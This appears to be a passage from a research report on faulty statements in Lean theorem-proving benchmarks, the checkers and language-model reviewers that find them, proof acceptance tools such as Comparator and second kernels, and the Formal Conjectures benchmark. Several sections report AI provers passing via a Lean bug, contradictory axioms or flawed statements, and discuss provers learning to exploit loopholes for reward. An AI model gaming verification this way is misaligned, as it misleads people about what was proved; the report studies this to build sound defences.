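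A benchmark with a constant number of defects becomes less useful as provers improve. The same flawed set is equivalent to about 1,500 clean items if the true pass rate is 16%, roughly where the best provers started on FormalMATH, but to only about 21 if the true rate is 95%.

The bias can be partly corrected. If experts inspected a random 400 of the 5,560 items and found that 5% were unprovable, a tester could divide the raw score by 0.95. The small sample would introduce some error of its own, but the typical error would still fall from 2.6 points to about 0.9, making the flawed set about as accurate as a clean set of 3,000 items. This works only if the experts recognize the unprovable items and if those items, once corrected, would be no harder or easier than the rest. Other defects make items too easy and raise the score, which may partly offset the effect of the unprovable items, but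 it would be unwise to rely on that.

### When defects matter less, and when they matter more

Defects do less harm when a benchmark is used to rank systems on the same items. No system can prove an unprovable item, so if 5% of the items are unprovable, a true lead of 10 points appears as 9.5. A larger benchmark also makes small leads less likely to be luck. A lead of 2 points is only 2 problems on a benchmark of 100, which could easily be luck, but 111 problems on one of 5,560. The ranking can still be wrong if some systems are better than others at exploiting faulty statements, for example by looking for contradictory assumptions.

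Training data can tolerate even more errors. If a statement is unprovable, the prover wastes computing time and produces no proof to learn from. If the statement is true but differs from the original problem, the prover can still learn from the checked proof. *Advancing Theorem Proving in LLMs Through Large-Scale Synthetic Data* (Xin and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained on 8 million machine-made statements with proofs. The model solved 50% of miniF2F, compared with 41% for the previous best system. Unfaithful pairs do more harm when used to train translation models, which learn to make the same mistakes.

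Defects matter most when a claim depends on the absolute score, such as a claim that a system solves 90% of undergraduate problems, or when the best systems are close to the maximum score. They can also distort comparisons between topics if some topics are harder to translate than others. In FormalMATH, the model judges all agreed on about 30% of the high-school translations but on only 4.6% of those from HARDMath, the source of the faulty integral problem. A low score on undergraduate analysis could therefore reflect bad statements as well as weak provers.

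## An audit of five Lean benchmarks

How much harm defects do depends on how common they are. Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for them in five widely used Lean benchmarks. Two of these are miniF2F and FormalMATH, and the other three are:

- ProofNet, which has 371 undergraduate problems in analysis, algebra and topology, taken from textbooks.
- CombiBench, which has 100 problems in combinatorics. *CombiBench* (2025) explains that earlier benchmarks had neglected the subject. PutnamBench has only 26 such problems, and the IMO problems in miniF2F are all algebra and number theory.
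- ProverBench, which the company DeepSeek released. It has 15 problems from recent AIME contests (an American high-school competition) and 310 from textbooks and tutorials.

Other teams have corrected some of these benchmarks or moved them to newer releases of Lean, so several versions are in use. The audit covers 13 versions with a total of 10,318 statements, many of which are near-copies of each other.

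### Three classes of fault

Many of the faults are formal statements that do not match the original problem. Problem 6 of the 1983 IMO is to prove an inequality about the side lengths of a triangle and determine when equality holds. Several versions of miniF2F include only the inequality, so a prover can get full credit without doing the second part.

Testers can also wrongly accept proofs. Before version 4.20.0, Lean had a bug that let one proof-search command report success for a theorem that the kernel had never checked. At least three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's reported solutions passed this way, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench. Rute (2025) pointed out that a routine check of each proof's axioms would have caught them.

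The last class is decay, which happens because Lean and Mathlib keep changing. One ProofNet exercise is about perfect sets, which are closed sets without isolated points. Mathlib had no definition of these when ProofNet appeared, so the formal statement spelled out the condition. A later version, ProofNet#, uses Mathlib's new definition. The two versions are mathematically equivalent, but Mathlib has many theorems about its own definition, so the exercise may now be easier.

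Ammanamanchi and colleagues also put problems that were wrong from the start in this class. One ProverBench item is about integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. Substituting u = y − 2x gives u² − 3x² = 1, whose positive solutions satisfy u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. The source text swaps u and x, so even a perfect translation into Lean would be false. The swapped formula gives x = 2 and y = 5 as the first solution, which makes the left side of the original equation 28 and the right side 40.

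Among unfaithful statements, Ammanamanchi and colleagues distinguish omissions from mistranslations. Leaving out part of the conclusion makes a problem easier, which they describe as the typical effect of an omission, but leaving out an assumption makes the theorem more general, and therefore harder or false. For example, an early CombiBench item stated that 997 points in a plane always have at least 1,991 different midpoints between them, but didn't require the points to be different. This is false because if all 997 points coincide, there is only one midpoint.

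A missing assumption can also be harmless. One of the audit's main examples is a ProofNet exercise about a linear map from a space V, where the Lean version doesn't say that V is finite-dimensional. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this condition essential, but the theorem holds in any dimension because it needs only the fact that every subspace has a complement. That fact follows from the axiom of choice, one of Lean's standard axioms. The Lean statement is therefore more general than the exercise but still true. Even careful auditors can misjudge a statement, which is a reason to treat individual verdicts with some caution.

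### How the static checkers work

Lean gives most arithmetic operations a value for every input, even where mathematicians would call the result undefined. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and division by zero gives zero, so 2/0 = 0. These conventions save users from having to justify every expression, but they can change what a statement means.

A FormalMATH item compares two sets of numbers. M contains the numbers a² + 1 and N contains the numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The task is to prove that N contains all of M and at least one other number:

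```lean
{x : ℕ | ∃ a : ℕ, 0 < a ∧ x = a^2 + 1} ⊂
  {x : ℕ | ∃ b : ℕ, 0 < b ∧ x = b^2 - 4 * b + 5}
```

M is {2, 5, 10, 17, …}. The members of N depend on how subtraction works:

| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b² − 4b + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| The same in Lean's natural numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

In ordinary arithmetic, N is M with the number 1 added. In Lean, N lacks both 1 and 2, so M contains N instead of the other way around, and the theorem is false.

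Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote static checkers, programs that look for such patterns in a statement without trying to solve the problem. When a checker finds a subtraction a − b of natural numbers, it runs Lean's automatic tactics to try to prove b ≤ a from the available assumptions, and issues a warning if they fail. In the example, the condition is 4b ≤ b², which is false when b is 1, 2 or 3. For a division, the condition is that the divisor is not zero, and for a square root, that the number under the root is not negative.

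A statement that triggers a warning may still be correct. For example, n(n − 1) would trigger one because n could be 0, but its value is then 0 under either kind of subtraction. The tactics also prove only about 60% of the conditions that hold, so many warnings concern safe expressions.

Other checkers can establish a fault with certainty. One searches for a counterexample among small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10. Another tries to derive a contradiction from the assumptions. FormalMATH has an item with such a contradiction, about a sequence in which the terms a_d, over all divisors d of n, add up to 2ⁿ. The English problem requires n to be positive, but the Lean version omits this condition. Mathlib's set of divisors of 0 is empty, so for n = 0 the assumption becomes 0 = 1, from which anything can be proved. A third checker looks for axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts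 without proof.

### 4,833 findings and 398 certified faults

The checkers produced 4,833 findings, of which Ammanamanchi and colleagues count 398 as mechanically certified.

| Benchmark | Version | Problems | All findings | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMATH | full | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| FormalMATH | Lite | 425 | 213 | 6 |
| ProverBench | DeepSeek's release | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet | original | 371 | 82 | 5 |
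| ProofNet | ProofNet# | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| miniF2F | v2c | 488 | 193 | 8 |
| miniF2F | v2s | 488 | 181 | 8 |
| miniF2F | Lean 4 port, November 2023 | 488 | 79 | 13 |
| miniF2F | Lean 4 port, current | 488 | 135 | 6 |
| miniF2F | Harmonic's, in its own split | 485 | 74 | 0 |
| miniF2F | Harmonic's, in the original split | 485 | 74 | 0 |
| miniF2F | Kimina's revision (test set only) | 244 | 37 | 1 |
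| CombiBench | current | 100 | 78 | 1 |

Ammanamanchi and colleagues stress that these totals are not error rates. FormalMATH Lite is part of the full FormalMATH, the two Harmonic rows contain the same statements, and one statement can produce several findings. The number of findings is also a poor guide to quality. Corrections to the Lean 4 port of miniF2F reduced its certified faults from 13 to 6, while its findings rose from 79 to 135.

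Half of the certified faults (199) come from facts that ProverBench declares as axioms. One of these axioms is that if a is greater than −1, then so is −a/(1 + a). This is true, but a prover could cite it without proving it. In a chat thread, Rute and Zhu (2025) discussed a worse problem, ProverBench items whose axioms contradict each other, which lets a prover prove anything. Rute thought that DeepSeek's model might have "solved" some of these items and so inflated its score.

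The full version of FormalMATH has 141 of the other 199 certified faults, affecting at most 2.5% of its statements. When it was released, Rute (2025) predicted that a largely automatic process would probably leave a lot of mistakes. The certified rate seems fairly low, but the checkers can certify only crude faults.

A second audit, *Ground False*, suggests that the static checkers miss many faults. It examined 367 statements from ProofNet and judged 104 (28%) to be mathematically false and another 100 (27%) to be unfaithful without being false. The static checkers had certified only five faults in the original ProofNet and one in ProofNet#. The two audits may have used different versions, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gap. The checkers can refute a false claim in number theory by trying small integers, but this doesn't work for claims about topological spaces.

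### Language models as reviewers

To find errors in meaning, Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave language models the English problem and the Lean statement. They used 92 problems that already had reliable verdicts, mostly from user reports and comparisons between versions. Each model checked every problem for six types of error, giving 552 answers.

Recall is the share of real errors that a model flags, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.

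| Model | Recall | Precision | Cost for 92 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 0.91 | 0.24 | $6.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | 0.87 | 0.30 | $13.71 |
| Gemini Flash without reasoning | 0.80 | 0.28 | $0.48 |

GPT-5.2's figures imply that it raised roughly 320 alarms, about 240 of them false. Some of the alarms counted as false may still have been useful, because a model got no credit if it flagged a real fault under the wrong type. All the models were better at detecting missing conditions and wrong definitions than mistranslations.

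A reviewer like this cannot replace an expert, but it can show an expert where to look first. Reviewing all 92 problems with GPT-5.2 cost about as much as FormalMATH's human review of a single statement. The main risk is that benchmark builders will treat a review that finds no errors as proof of faithfulness, even though the model misses about one error in eleven on problems chosen for their known faults.

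The models were less convincing as filters for the static checkers' warnings. In a labelled sample of 55 warnings from ProverBench, 42 were real, meaning that nothing in the statement ruled out the bad case. Gemini Flash classified 83% correctly, but calling every warning real would have been right for 76%. GPT-5.2 reduced one set of 427 ProverBench warnings to 277. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that it kept every confirmed fault, but this is hard to reconcile with the labelled sample, in which it wrongly dismissed seven real warnings.

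### Effects on scores

Ammanamanchi and colleagues picked 20 unprovable items from four of the datasets, repaired them by hand and gave both versions to two provers. Neither prover solved any of the originals. After the repairs, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two.

Unprovable items lower strong provers' scores the most, as the estimates for FormalMATH showed. If all 141 certified faults in FormalMATH made their items unprovable, a prover that could otherwise solve nearly everything would lose about 2.5 percentage points, which may be more than its gap to the closest competitor.

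Repairs can also lower scores. The provers that Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested solved fewer of ProofNet's weakened statements after correction, as Ospanov and colleagues had found for miniF2F. Such faults affect some systems more than others. Zhu reported in the 2025 thread that both the Kimina and DeepSeek teams had overlooked a faulty statement in one miniF2F test problem. Kimina's prover failed on the problem, while DeepSeek's apparently solved it by exploiting the error.

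### What an acceptance check must guarantee

Even if every statement in a benchmark is right, a tester must check that each submission proves its statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of increasingly strict checks, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones. The blue double check marks that normally indicate success in Lean's editor protect against honest mistakes in the current theorem, but don't show whether the proof relies on an unfinished result elsewhere.

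A test of AI provers needs four guarantees:

- The submission proves the same statement, not an easier theorem under the same name.
- The definitions behind the statement are unchanged. Otherwise the text could match perfectly while a word like "prime" means something else.
- The proof uses only permitted axioms. The usual list has three, including the axiom of choice, and an unfinished proof shows up as an extra one.
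- At least one kernel besides Lean's own accepts the proof, in case Lean's kernel has a bug.

Comparator, a tool from the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, provides these guarantees when the tester enables a second kernel. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the FRO built it for AIMO, a series of AI mathematics competitions. The tester first writes a trusted file, the challenge, that contains the statement with the proof left blank. Comparator then works as follows:

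1. It builds the challenge and the submitted solution in a sandbox, an isolated environment where malicious code can do little damage.
2. It exports both to a plain data format.
3. It compares the two statements and every definition they depend on.
4. It checks the solution's axioms against the permitted list.
5. It passes the exported solution to Lean's kernel and any other kernels that the tester has chosen.

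Comparator cannot check whether the challenge is faithful to the English problem. It is also not enough on its own for problems that ask for an answer, because a system can fill in the blank by restating the question, as Topaz pointed out for PutnamBench. Reservoir therefore advises having a person or another program check every such answer.

Other tools try to check the statement as well as the proof. *ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, combines an axiom check and a list of banned tactics with a search for counterexamples and a score for how well the Lean and English statements match. The search and the score are less dependable because they share the limitations of the static checkers and model reviewers.

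Comparator is fairly new. Rute (2025) described it in *Does anyone use Comparator?* in December 2025 as at best a beta version, but urged people to try it because AI systems were producing the kind of proofs it is meant to check. Earlier scores generally rest on each team's own checks.

### The kernel bug of July 2026

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted the proof even though it was invalid. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that the kernel had skipped a check on part of a complicated kind of definition. Three days after Kumar published the proof, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short derivation of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour.

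The false proof had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. Nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel had skipped, but the copy in use was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which its developer had just fixed. The proof exploited both bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned that the kernel bug could be exploited even with Comparator, and advised users to update nanoda too.

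Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, takes the incident as evidence against relying on a second checker. Paulson, who created Isabelle, knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compares the practice to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it has broken down too.

De Moura draws the opposite conclusion, because fooling both kernels took two different bugs. His case is stronger. OpenAI helped the Lean FRO search for more bugs with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity, and nanoda caught every one they found in Lean's kernel. Nobody had used those bugs to publish a false theorem, so they are not quite the cases Paulson asked for, but they show that a second kernel can catch real mistakes in the first.

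Faulty statements are a more pressing problem for benchmarks than kernel bugs, because every prover tested on a benchmark has to deal with its false statements. Only code that sends a definition directly to the kernel could reach the July bug, and an ordinary proof does not do this. An earlier bug that month, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, did not affect Comparator, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026).

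It is less clear how often AI systems exploit bugs in Lean without being told to. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect provers trained by trial and error to find and exploit any loophole that increases their reward. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not having seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless explicitly asked to. The DeepSeek proofs that the kernel never checked don't necessarily contradict this, because if a faulty check rewards a bad proof during training, similar proofs become more common whether or not the model has anything like an intention to cheat.

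Lean's developers have since made it much easier to check a proof with more than one kernel. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Lean 4.35.0 includes four additional kernels and a command that runs them all. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, which makes the argument slightly circular, and a bug in Lean's compiler could still undermine the guarantee. A Rust translation, con-ron, reduces the compiler risk. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, so time is no longer a good reason to skip a second check of benchmark proofs.

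### Release standards and repairs

Ammanamanchi and colleagues propose several rules for anyone who publishes a Lean benchmark:

- Mark unsolved statements with `proof_wanted`, which doesn't let other proofs cite them. The usual placeholder, `sorry`, does.
- Turn off the feature that adds missing variables automatically. With it on, Lean can treat a mistyped name as a new variable, and the faulty statement still compiles.
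- Run the static checkers.
- Never declare axioms.
- Name the versions of Lean and Mathlib that the benchmark is meant for.
- Check that each Lean statement includes every part of the English problem, with a language model for the first pass.

Most of these rules take almost no effort to follow, so there seems to be little reason for a builder to ignore them. The first matters less for testers who check axioms, because a proof that cites an unfinished theorem inherits its extra axiom, which the check detects. The last rule addresses the most serious faults and is the only one that takes much work, since an expert has to review what the model flags.

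Acceptance checks become outdated, as statements do. Some Lean tactics run compiled code and accept the result without having the kernel repeat the calculation. Up to version 4.28, Lean reported this as a single named axiom, but it now creates a separate axiom for each calculation. A check that looked only for the old name would miss the new axioms, but one that permits only the three standard axioms would still reject proofs that use them.

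Even the axioms that Lean reports for an unchanged file can vary between versions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, a web page about the site's own 26 Lean files, describes a one-line proof that uses two of Lean's three standard axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and all three in 4.36.0. The theorem still means the same, but a tester who did not permit the axiom of choice would now reject its proof. Two of the 26 files no longer compiled.

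*Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning with Formal/Informal Statements* (2025) sets a higher standard. It calls a benchmark complete if it includes statements and proofs in both English and Lean, all verified by its creators. (Elsewhere in this report, completeness means coverage.) Requiring a Lean proof of every item would have kept all 104 false statements out of ProofNet. It would not have caught weakened statements, which are often easy to prove. Publishing the proofs would risk contamination, but builders could avoid this by keeping them private.

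Before the audit was published, maintainers had already fixed some of the faults it describes. CombiBench now requires the 997 points to be distinct, and its maintainers have fixed an item with contradictory assumptions about a repeating sequence of letters. ProofNet# corrects many of ProofNet's statements. The maintainers do not appear to have replied publicly to the audit.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues have released corrected snapshots, which add to the number of versions in use. They found that papers often do not specify which version of miniF2F they tested, although the number of certified faults ranges from 0 to 13 across versions. Some newer papers do, such as *Pythagoras-Prover*, which uses Kimina's revision, in which the checkers certified one fault in 244 problems.

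## Formal Conjectures: open problems as a benchmark

*Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's attempt to build a benchmark from open problems. The main advantage of open problems is that a model cannot have memorized a proof that nobody has found. Unlike the competition sets, the benchmark is also not yet saturated. However, a mistake in the Lean statement of an open problem can go unnoticed for years, because there is no known solution that a builder could formalize to test the statement.

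### What the collection contains

As of November 2026, the collection has 7,559 Lean statements. Of these, 1,642 are open conjectures and 2,923 are solved problems, which have a known informal proof that a system can try to formalize. The other 2,994 are supporting statements, mostly small lemmas that test definitions. The project accepts outside contributions and has grown quickly. In a 2025 talk, *The Formal Conjectures repo*, Firsching counted 448 open conjectures and 334 solved problems.

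| Source | Open | Solved | Supporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős Problems, Thomas Bloom's website | 827 | 1,943 | 654 |
| OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences | 190 | 155 | 1,455 |
| Wikipedia | 286 | 277 | 316 |
| Journal papers and preprints | 133 | 224 | 243 |
| Ben Green's list of open problems | 98 | 146 | 40 |
| Other | 108 | 178 | 286 |

One problem often leads to several statements. For example, the Hadamard conjecture is that for every positive integer k, there is a 4k × 4k grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. The full conjecture can appear alongside the solved cases, up to k = 166, and the first open case, k = 167.

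Each statement has a category label and one or more subject labels. Number theory accounts for 62% of the statements and combinatorics for 31%, with some overlap, while algebraic geometry accounts for about 2%.

Some problems need an answer as well as a proof, and the collection gives the answer its own definition:

```lean
def smallest_n.answer : ℕ := sorry

@[question value]
theorem smallest_n : IsLeast {n : ℕ | P n} smallest_n.answer := by
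  sorry
```

Here P stands for some property, and the task is to find the smallest number that has it. A system must replace both uses of `sorry`. Declaring the answer's type in advance prevents the answer from changing the meaning of the theorem. If the theorem were `1 / 2 * 2 = sorry`, a system could fill in the natural number 0, because Lean would then round 1/2 down to 0. As in PutnamBench, a person still has to judge whether the answer solves the problem or only restates it.

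The collection now states each yes-or-no question as a direct claim instead of leaving a blank for the answer. A system can prove either the claim or its negation.

### Two frozen samples

Firsching and colleagues drew two random samples of 100 statements each so that researchers can compare systems while the collection changes. One sample contains only open conjectures, and in the first runs, with modest budgets, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two DeepMind provers solved none of them.

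The other sample comes from everything that is not open. Systems did much better when they could run Lean and correct their mistakes:

| Model | Single answer without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26.5% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.7% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.6% | 68% |

AlphaProof, a specialized prover with only 3 billion parameters, reached 48.7%. AlphaProof Nexus, which combines it with Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 66%.

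These figures are a limited measure of performance on research mathematics, because only 50 of the 100 statements are research-level theorems. Another 43 are tests or general lemmas about definitions, and seven are textbook results. A system could therefore score 50% without proving any research-level theorem, and Claude Opus 5, which scored 68%, may have proved as few as 18 of them. Firsching and colleagues have since released a second pair of samples. The new solved set is a better test because it contains only research-level results that had no formal proof at the time.

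### Checking a statement without a proof

The first safeguard is expert review. Every contribution needs approval from people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics. AI tools now help write most submissions, and reviewers also use language models to compare the Lean code with its source.

Contributors are also expected to prove test lemmas about any new definition. One definition in the collection, meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, required the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every natural number i. In Lean, the coefficients above a polynomial's degree are 0, which is even, so no polynomial satisfied the definition. Trying to prove a test lemma that 1 + x satisfies it would have exposed the mistake.

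About half of the supporting statements concern OEIS sequences. A natural way to test the Lean definition of a sequence is to prove that it gives the first few published terms. Such tests take little effort and are useful, but they check only the definitions, and a conjecture can still combine correct definitions in the wrong way.

The third safeguard is to run automatic provers on both the statement and its negation. FormalMATH's negation filter catches only false statements, but for open problems a proof of the statement itself is also suspicious, because an easy proof often means that the Lean version is easier than the real problem. This would not work for competition problems, which are supposed to have fairly short proofs. Firsching and colleagues report that the successful proofs they inspect mostly reveal misformalizations. The method misses wrong statements that are as hard as the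 right ones.

### The 291 repairs

By November 2026, the project had repaired 291 misformalizations, which Firsching and colleagues sort by where the error arose. In their audit, Ammanamanchi and colleagues instead sort faults mainly by what is wrong with the benchmark.

| Type | Repairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | 9 | misplaced brackets apply a limit to an equation instead of to its left side |
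| Semantic | 103 | the definition of odd coefficients overlooks the zeros above the degree |
| Misrepresentation | 140 | a claim that some graph exists fixes the graph's vertices in advance |
| Implicit convention | 23 | the source means "for all large N" but doesn't say so |
| Reporting | 15 | a later source changes "at most" to "equal to" |
| Mathematical | 1 | the original problem lacks a bound, which makes it trivial |

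The first three types make up 87% of the repairs. They are translation errors, which a Lean expert can usually fix without deep knowledge of the subject. The other types come from the informal text, and fixing them may require working out what a mathematician meant decades ago.

The table counts only the errors that people found, so it does not reliably show how common each type is, and its total is probably too low. The 291 repairs amount to less than 4% of the collection, but an audit of the 100 statements in the first solved sample found 14 that were unfaithful, including some that the project had already repaired. Of these 14, seven had slightly different meanings but were at least as hard as intended, four were unprovable, and three were too weak.

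### Erdős Problem 124: a faithful copy of the wrong problem

Problem 124 starts with a list of different whole numbers d, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. One example is 3, 4 and 7, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of powers of these numbers, with each power of each base used at most once.

In late 2025 Boris Alexeev gave the Formal Conjectures statement of Erdős Problem 124 to Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, and it found a proof within hours. Nguyễn (2025) shared the news with Lean users in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, and Kevin Buzzard replied that someone first needed to confirm the statement. The statement did contain an unintended extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof had not used it.

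The larger problem was in the source. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had left out an important assumption. Without it, the answer follows from Brown's criterion, a theorem that mathematicians already knew. The argument is short. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the powers in increasing order are

$$1,\ 1,\ 1,\ 3,\ 4,\ 7,\ 9,\ 16,\ 27,\ \ldots$$

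Brown's criterion guarantees that sums of such terms give every positive whole number if the list starts with 1 and each term is at most 1 more than the sum of all earlier terms. Let x be the next term. For each base d, the earlier powers of d add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), by the formula for a geometric series. Adding these bounds over all the bases gives at least x − 1, as the criterion requires.

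The harder version comes from a 1996 paper by Erdős and three coauthors. It excludes the smallest powers, such as 1, so the list no longer starts with 1 and this argument fails. Bloom noted in the thread that Aristotle's proof does not appear to help with it. He compared the solved version to a competition problem and doubted that anyone had seriously tried it before.

Comparing the Lean statement with Erdős's text would not have revealed this problem, because Erdős did ask the easier question in two problem collections from 1997. Only someone who knew the earlier paper could have suspected that he meant something else.

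### Erdős Problem 978: a repair that needed repairing

Problem 978 is about a polynomial f of degree k that has whole-number coefficients and is irreducible, meaning that it is not a product of simpler polynomials. A number is m-power-free if it is not divisible by the mth power of any prime. The original question was whether f(n) is (k − 2)-power-free for infinitely many n.

Attempts to state this in Lean showed that the question needed more assumptions. The following polynomial, which is irreducible and has degree 5, illustrates why:

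$$f(n) = n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3)(n+4) + 8$$

The product of five consecutive whole numbers is always a multiple of 8, so every f(n) is too. Since 8 = 2³, no value of f is 3-power-free, and the answer for this polynomial is no. Mathematicians would probably assume that the question excludes such cases, but a Lean statement must exclude them explicitly. The revised problem therefore assumes that k is greater than 3 and not a power of two, and that for every prime p there is some n for which p^(k−2) does not divide f(n).

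The November paper's wording has the correct exponent, k − 2, but in May 2026 the project's documentation page, Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 978*, gave a Lean version whose condition used p^(k−1). That version was still false, because the polynomial above satisfies its condition, since f(0) = 8 is not divisible by 2⁴ or by any odd prime. The mistake may have come from a related theorem on the same page about (k − 1)-power-free values, where k − 1 is the right exponent.

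### What AI systems have solved

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 Erdős statements then in the collection. In this system, Gemini writes proofs with gaps, AlphaProof tries to fill them, and a cheaper model ranks the unfinished proofs to guide the search. The system solved nine statements for a few hundred dollars each, not counting spending on the other 344. A simpler agent, which only alternated between Gemini and Lean, later solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest ones.

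Experts checked the Lean statement after each success. This takes much less work than checking all 353 statements equally closely, and it focuses effort where an error would lead to a false claim. But it misses any statement that an error has made unprovable, because that statement never has a success to prompt a check.

Problem 125 shows how a proof can expose an ambiguity. It concerns the sums a + b, where a has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, and b has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 4. The question is whether the set of these sums has positive density. The Lean statement first used natural density, which is the limit, as N grows, of the share of numbers up to N that belong to the set. This limit does not always exist. After the agent found a proof that used this reading, the problem was changed to use lower density, which always exists, and the agent proved that the lower density is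 zero.

The nine statements in the "nine of 353" figure come from seven problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, count four of these problems as unambiguously resolved. The other statements include separate parts of problems and a variant of a still-open problem.

Tsoukalas and colleagues also had Gemini translate 492 conjectures from the OEIS into Lean, of which AlphaProof Nexus proved 44. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) reused these statements to test general-purpose models with simple tools. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147 (30%) with up to $50 per conjecture, and Claude Fable 5 solved 44 of a random 100 with up to $200. A stricter check with Comparator lowered the Opus 4.8 count to 144, mainly because five of the statements had a defect.

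Many of these conjectures are obscure. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them, and 47% concern sequences whose OEIS entries list no references or links. The results therefore show that models can prove new theorems cheaply, but not that they can settle questions that many people have worked on.

For Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, Bloom picked the Erdős problems that seemed most interesting and difficult. These became 68 Lean statements, 50 of them from Formal Conjectures. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. Open problems range from forgotten exercises to famous conjectures, so a solve rate means little unless readers know who chose the problems and why.

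### Why it helps to write the statement first

The collection has also become a reference for checking major results. In 2026 people used statements already in it to confirm three of them:

- Levent Alpöge, using Claude Fable 5, found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture was that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, a measure of how it stretches space, is a nonzero constant.
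- Alpöge also announced a solution to the Hopf problem, which is whether the six-dimensional sphere can have a complex structure. The answer is yes.
- OpenAI proved that solutions of the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. This establishes two of the four alternatives in the official Millennium Prize problem.

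OpenAI's Lean statement for the Navier–Stokes result is the one in Formal Conjectures, with changes only to its imports, labels, namespace and notation.

A team that writes its own formal statement after finding a proof may choose a version that suits the proof, perhaps without noticing. It may also formalize only part of the result, as happened with about 38 of OpenAI's recent papers. If the statement was written before the proof was found, its author could not have adapted it to the proof. Other people have also had time to check the statement for mistakes, and provers have had time to try to refute it. When someone finds a proof, a tool such as Comparator can confirm that it proves exactly this statement.

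Publishing a statement early rules out one source of error and takes almost no effort, but it is not enough by itself. The statement of Problem 124 was public before Aristotle proved it, and the problem still turned out to be easier than the one in the 1996 paper.

### Statements that rest on long definitions

If a formal statement depends on thousands of lines of new definitions, reading the statement alone is not enough to check it. Xena gives the example of a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in algebraic geometry. The statement relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, partly because Mathlib does not define the cycle class map, which the conjecture needs.

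The Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups also depends on long definitions, and its file imports more than 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library, but the finished proof is evidence that the definitions are right. The Hodge conjecture has no proof, so people have to check its definitions by reading them and proving test lemmas. Automatic provers probably help less with this checking than they do for an elementary problem, because even a false statement can be hard to refute when it involves complicated objects.

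### Which problems get in, and how long they stay open

Most of the collection avoids this difficulty because its problems are easy to state. In the thread on Problem 124, Joseph Myers described the collection as "massively biased" toward areas whose definitions Mathlib already has. Buzzard gave the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture as an example of what was missing. The conjecture states that two quantities attached to an elliptic curve are equal. In November 2025, Mathlib defined elliptic curves but neither of the two quantities.

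Formal Conjectures now has 251 files of material that Mathlib lacks, including many definitions written for the project. Adding such material should gradually widen its coverage. For now, the collection represents open problems that are easy to express in Lean, especially those that interested Erdős. A high score on it would not show that a system can work in fields that depend on more elaborate theory.

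The set of open problems also keeps changing. Since Firsching and colleagues froze their first open sample, 17 of its 100 statements have been reclassified as solved. Three had already been settled in the literature, but the project's maintainers hadn't noticed. Such oversights are common. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems on Bloom's website went from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that some of the solutions were years old.

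The number of unsolved problems in Bloom's harder selection is also falling fast. People and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by October 29, 2026, about two months after the benchmark was created, according to its web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Because later models may learn published solutions in training, Adamczewski and Bloom suggest comparing models only on problems that were still open at every model's training cutoff. This makes each comparison fair but leaves fewer problems, which are likely to be the hardest.

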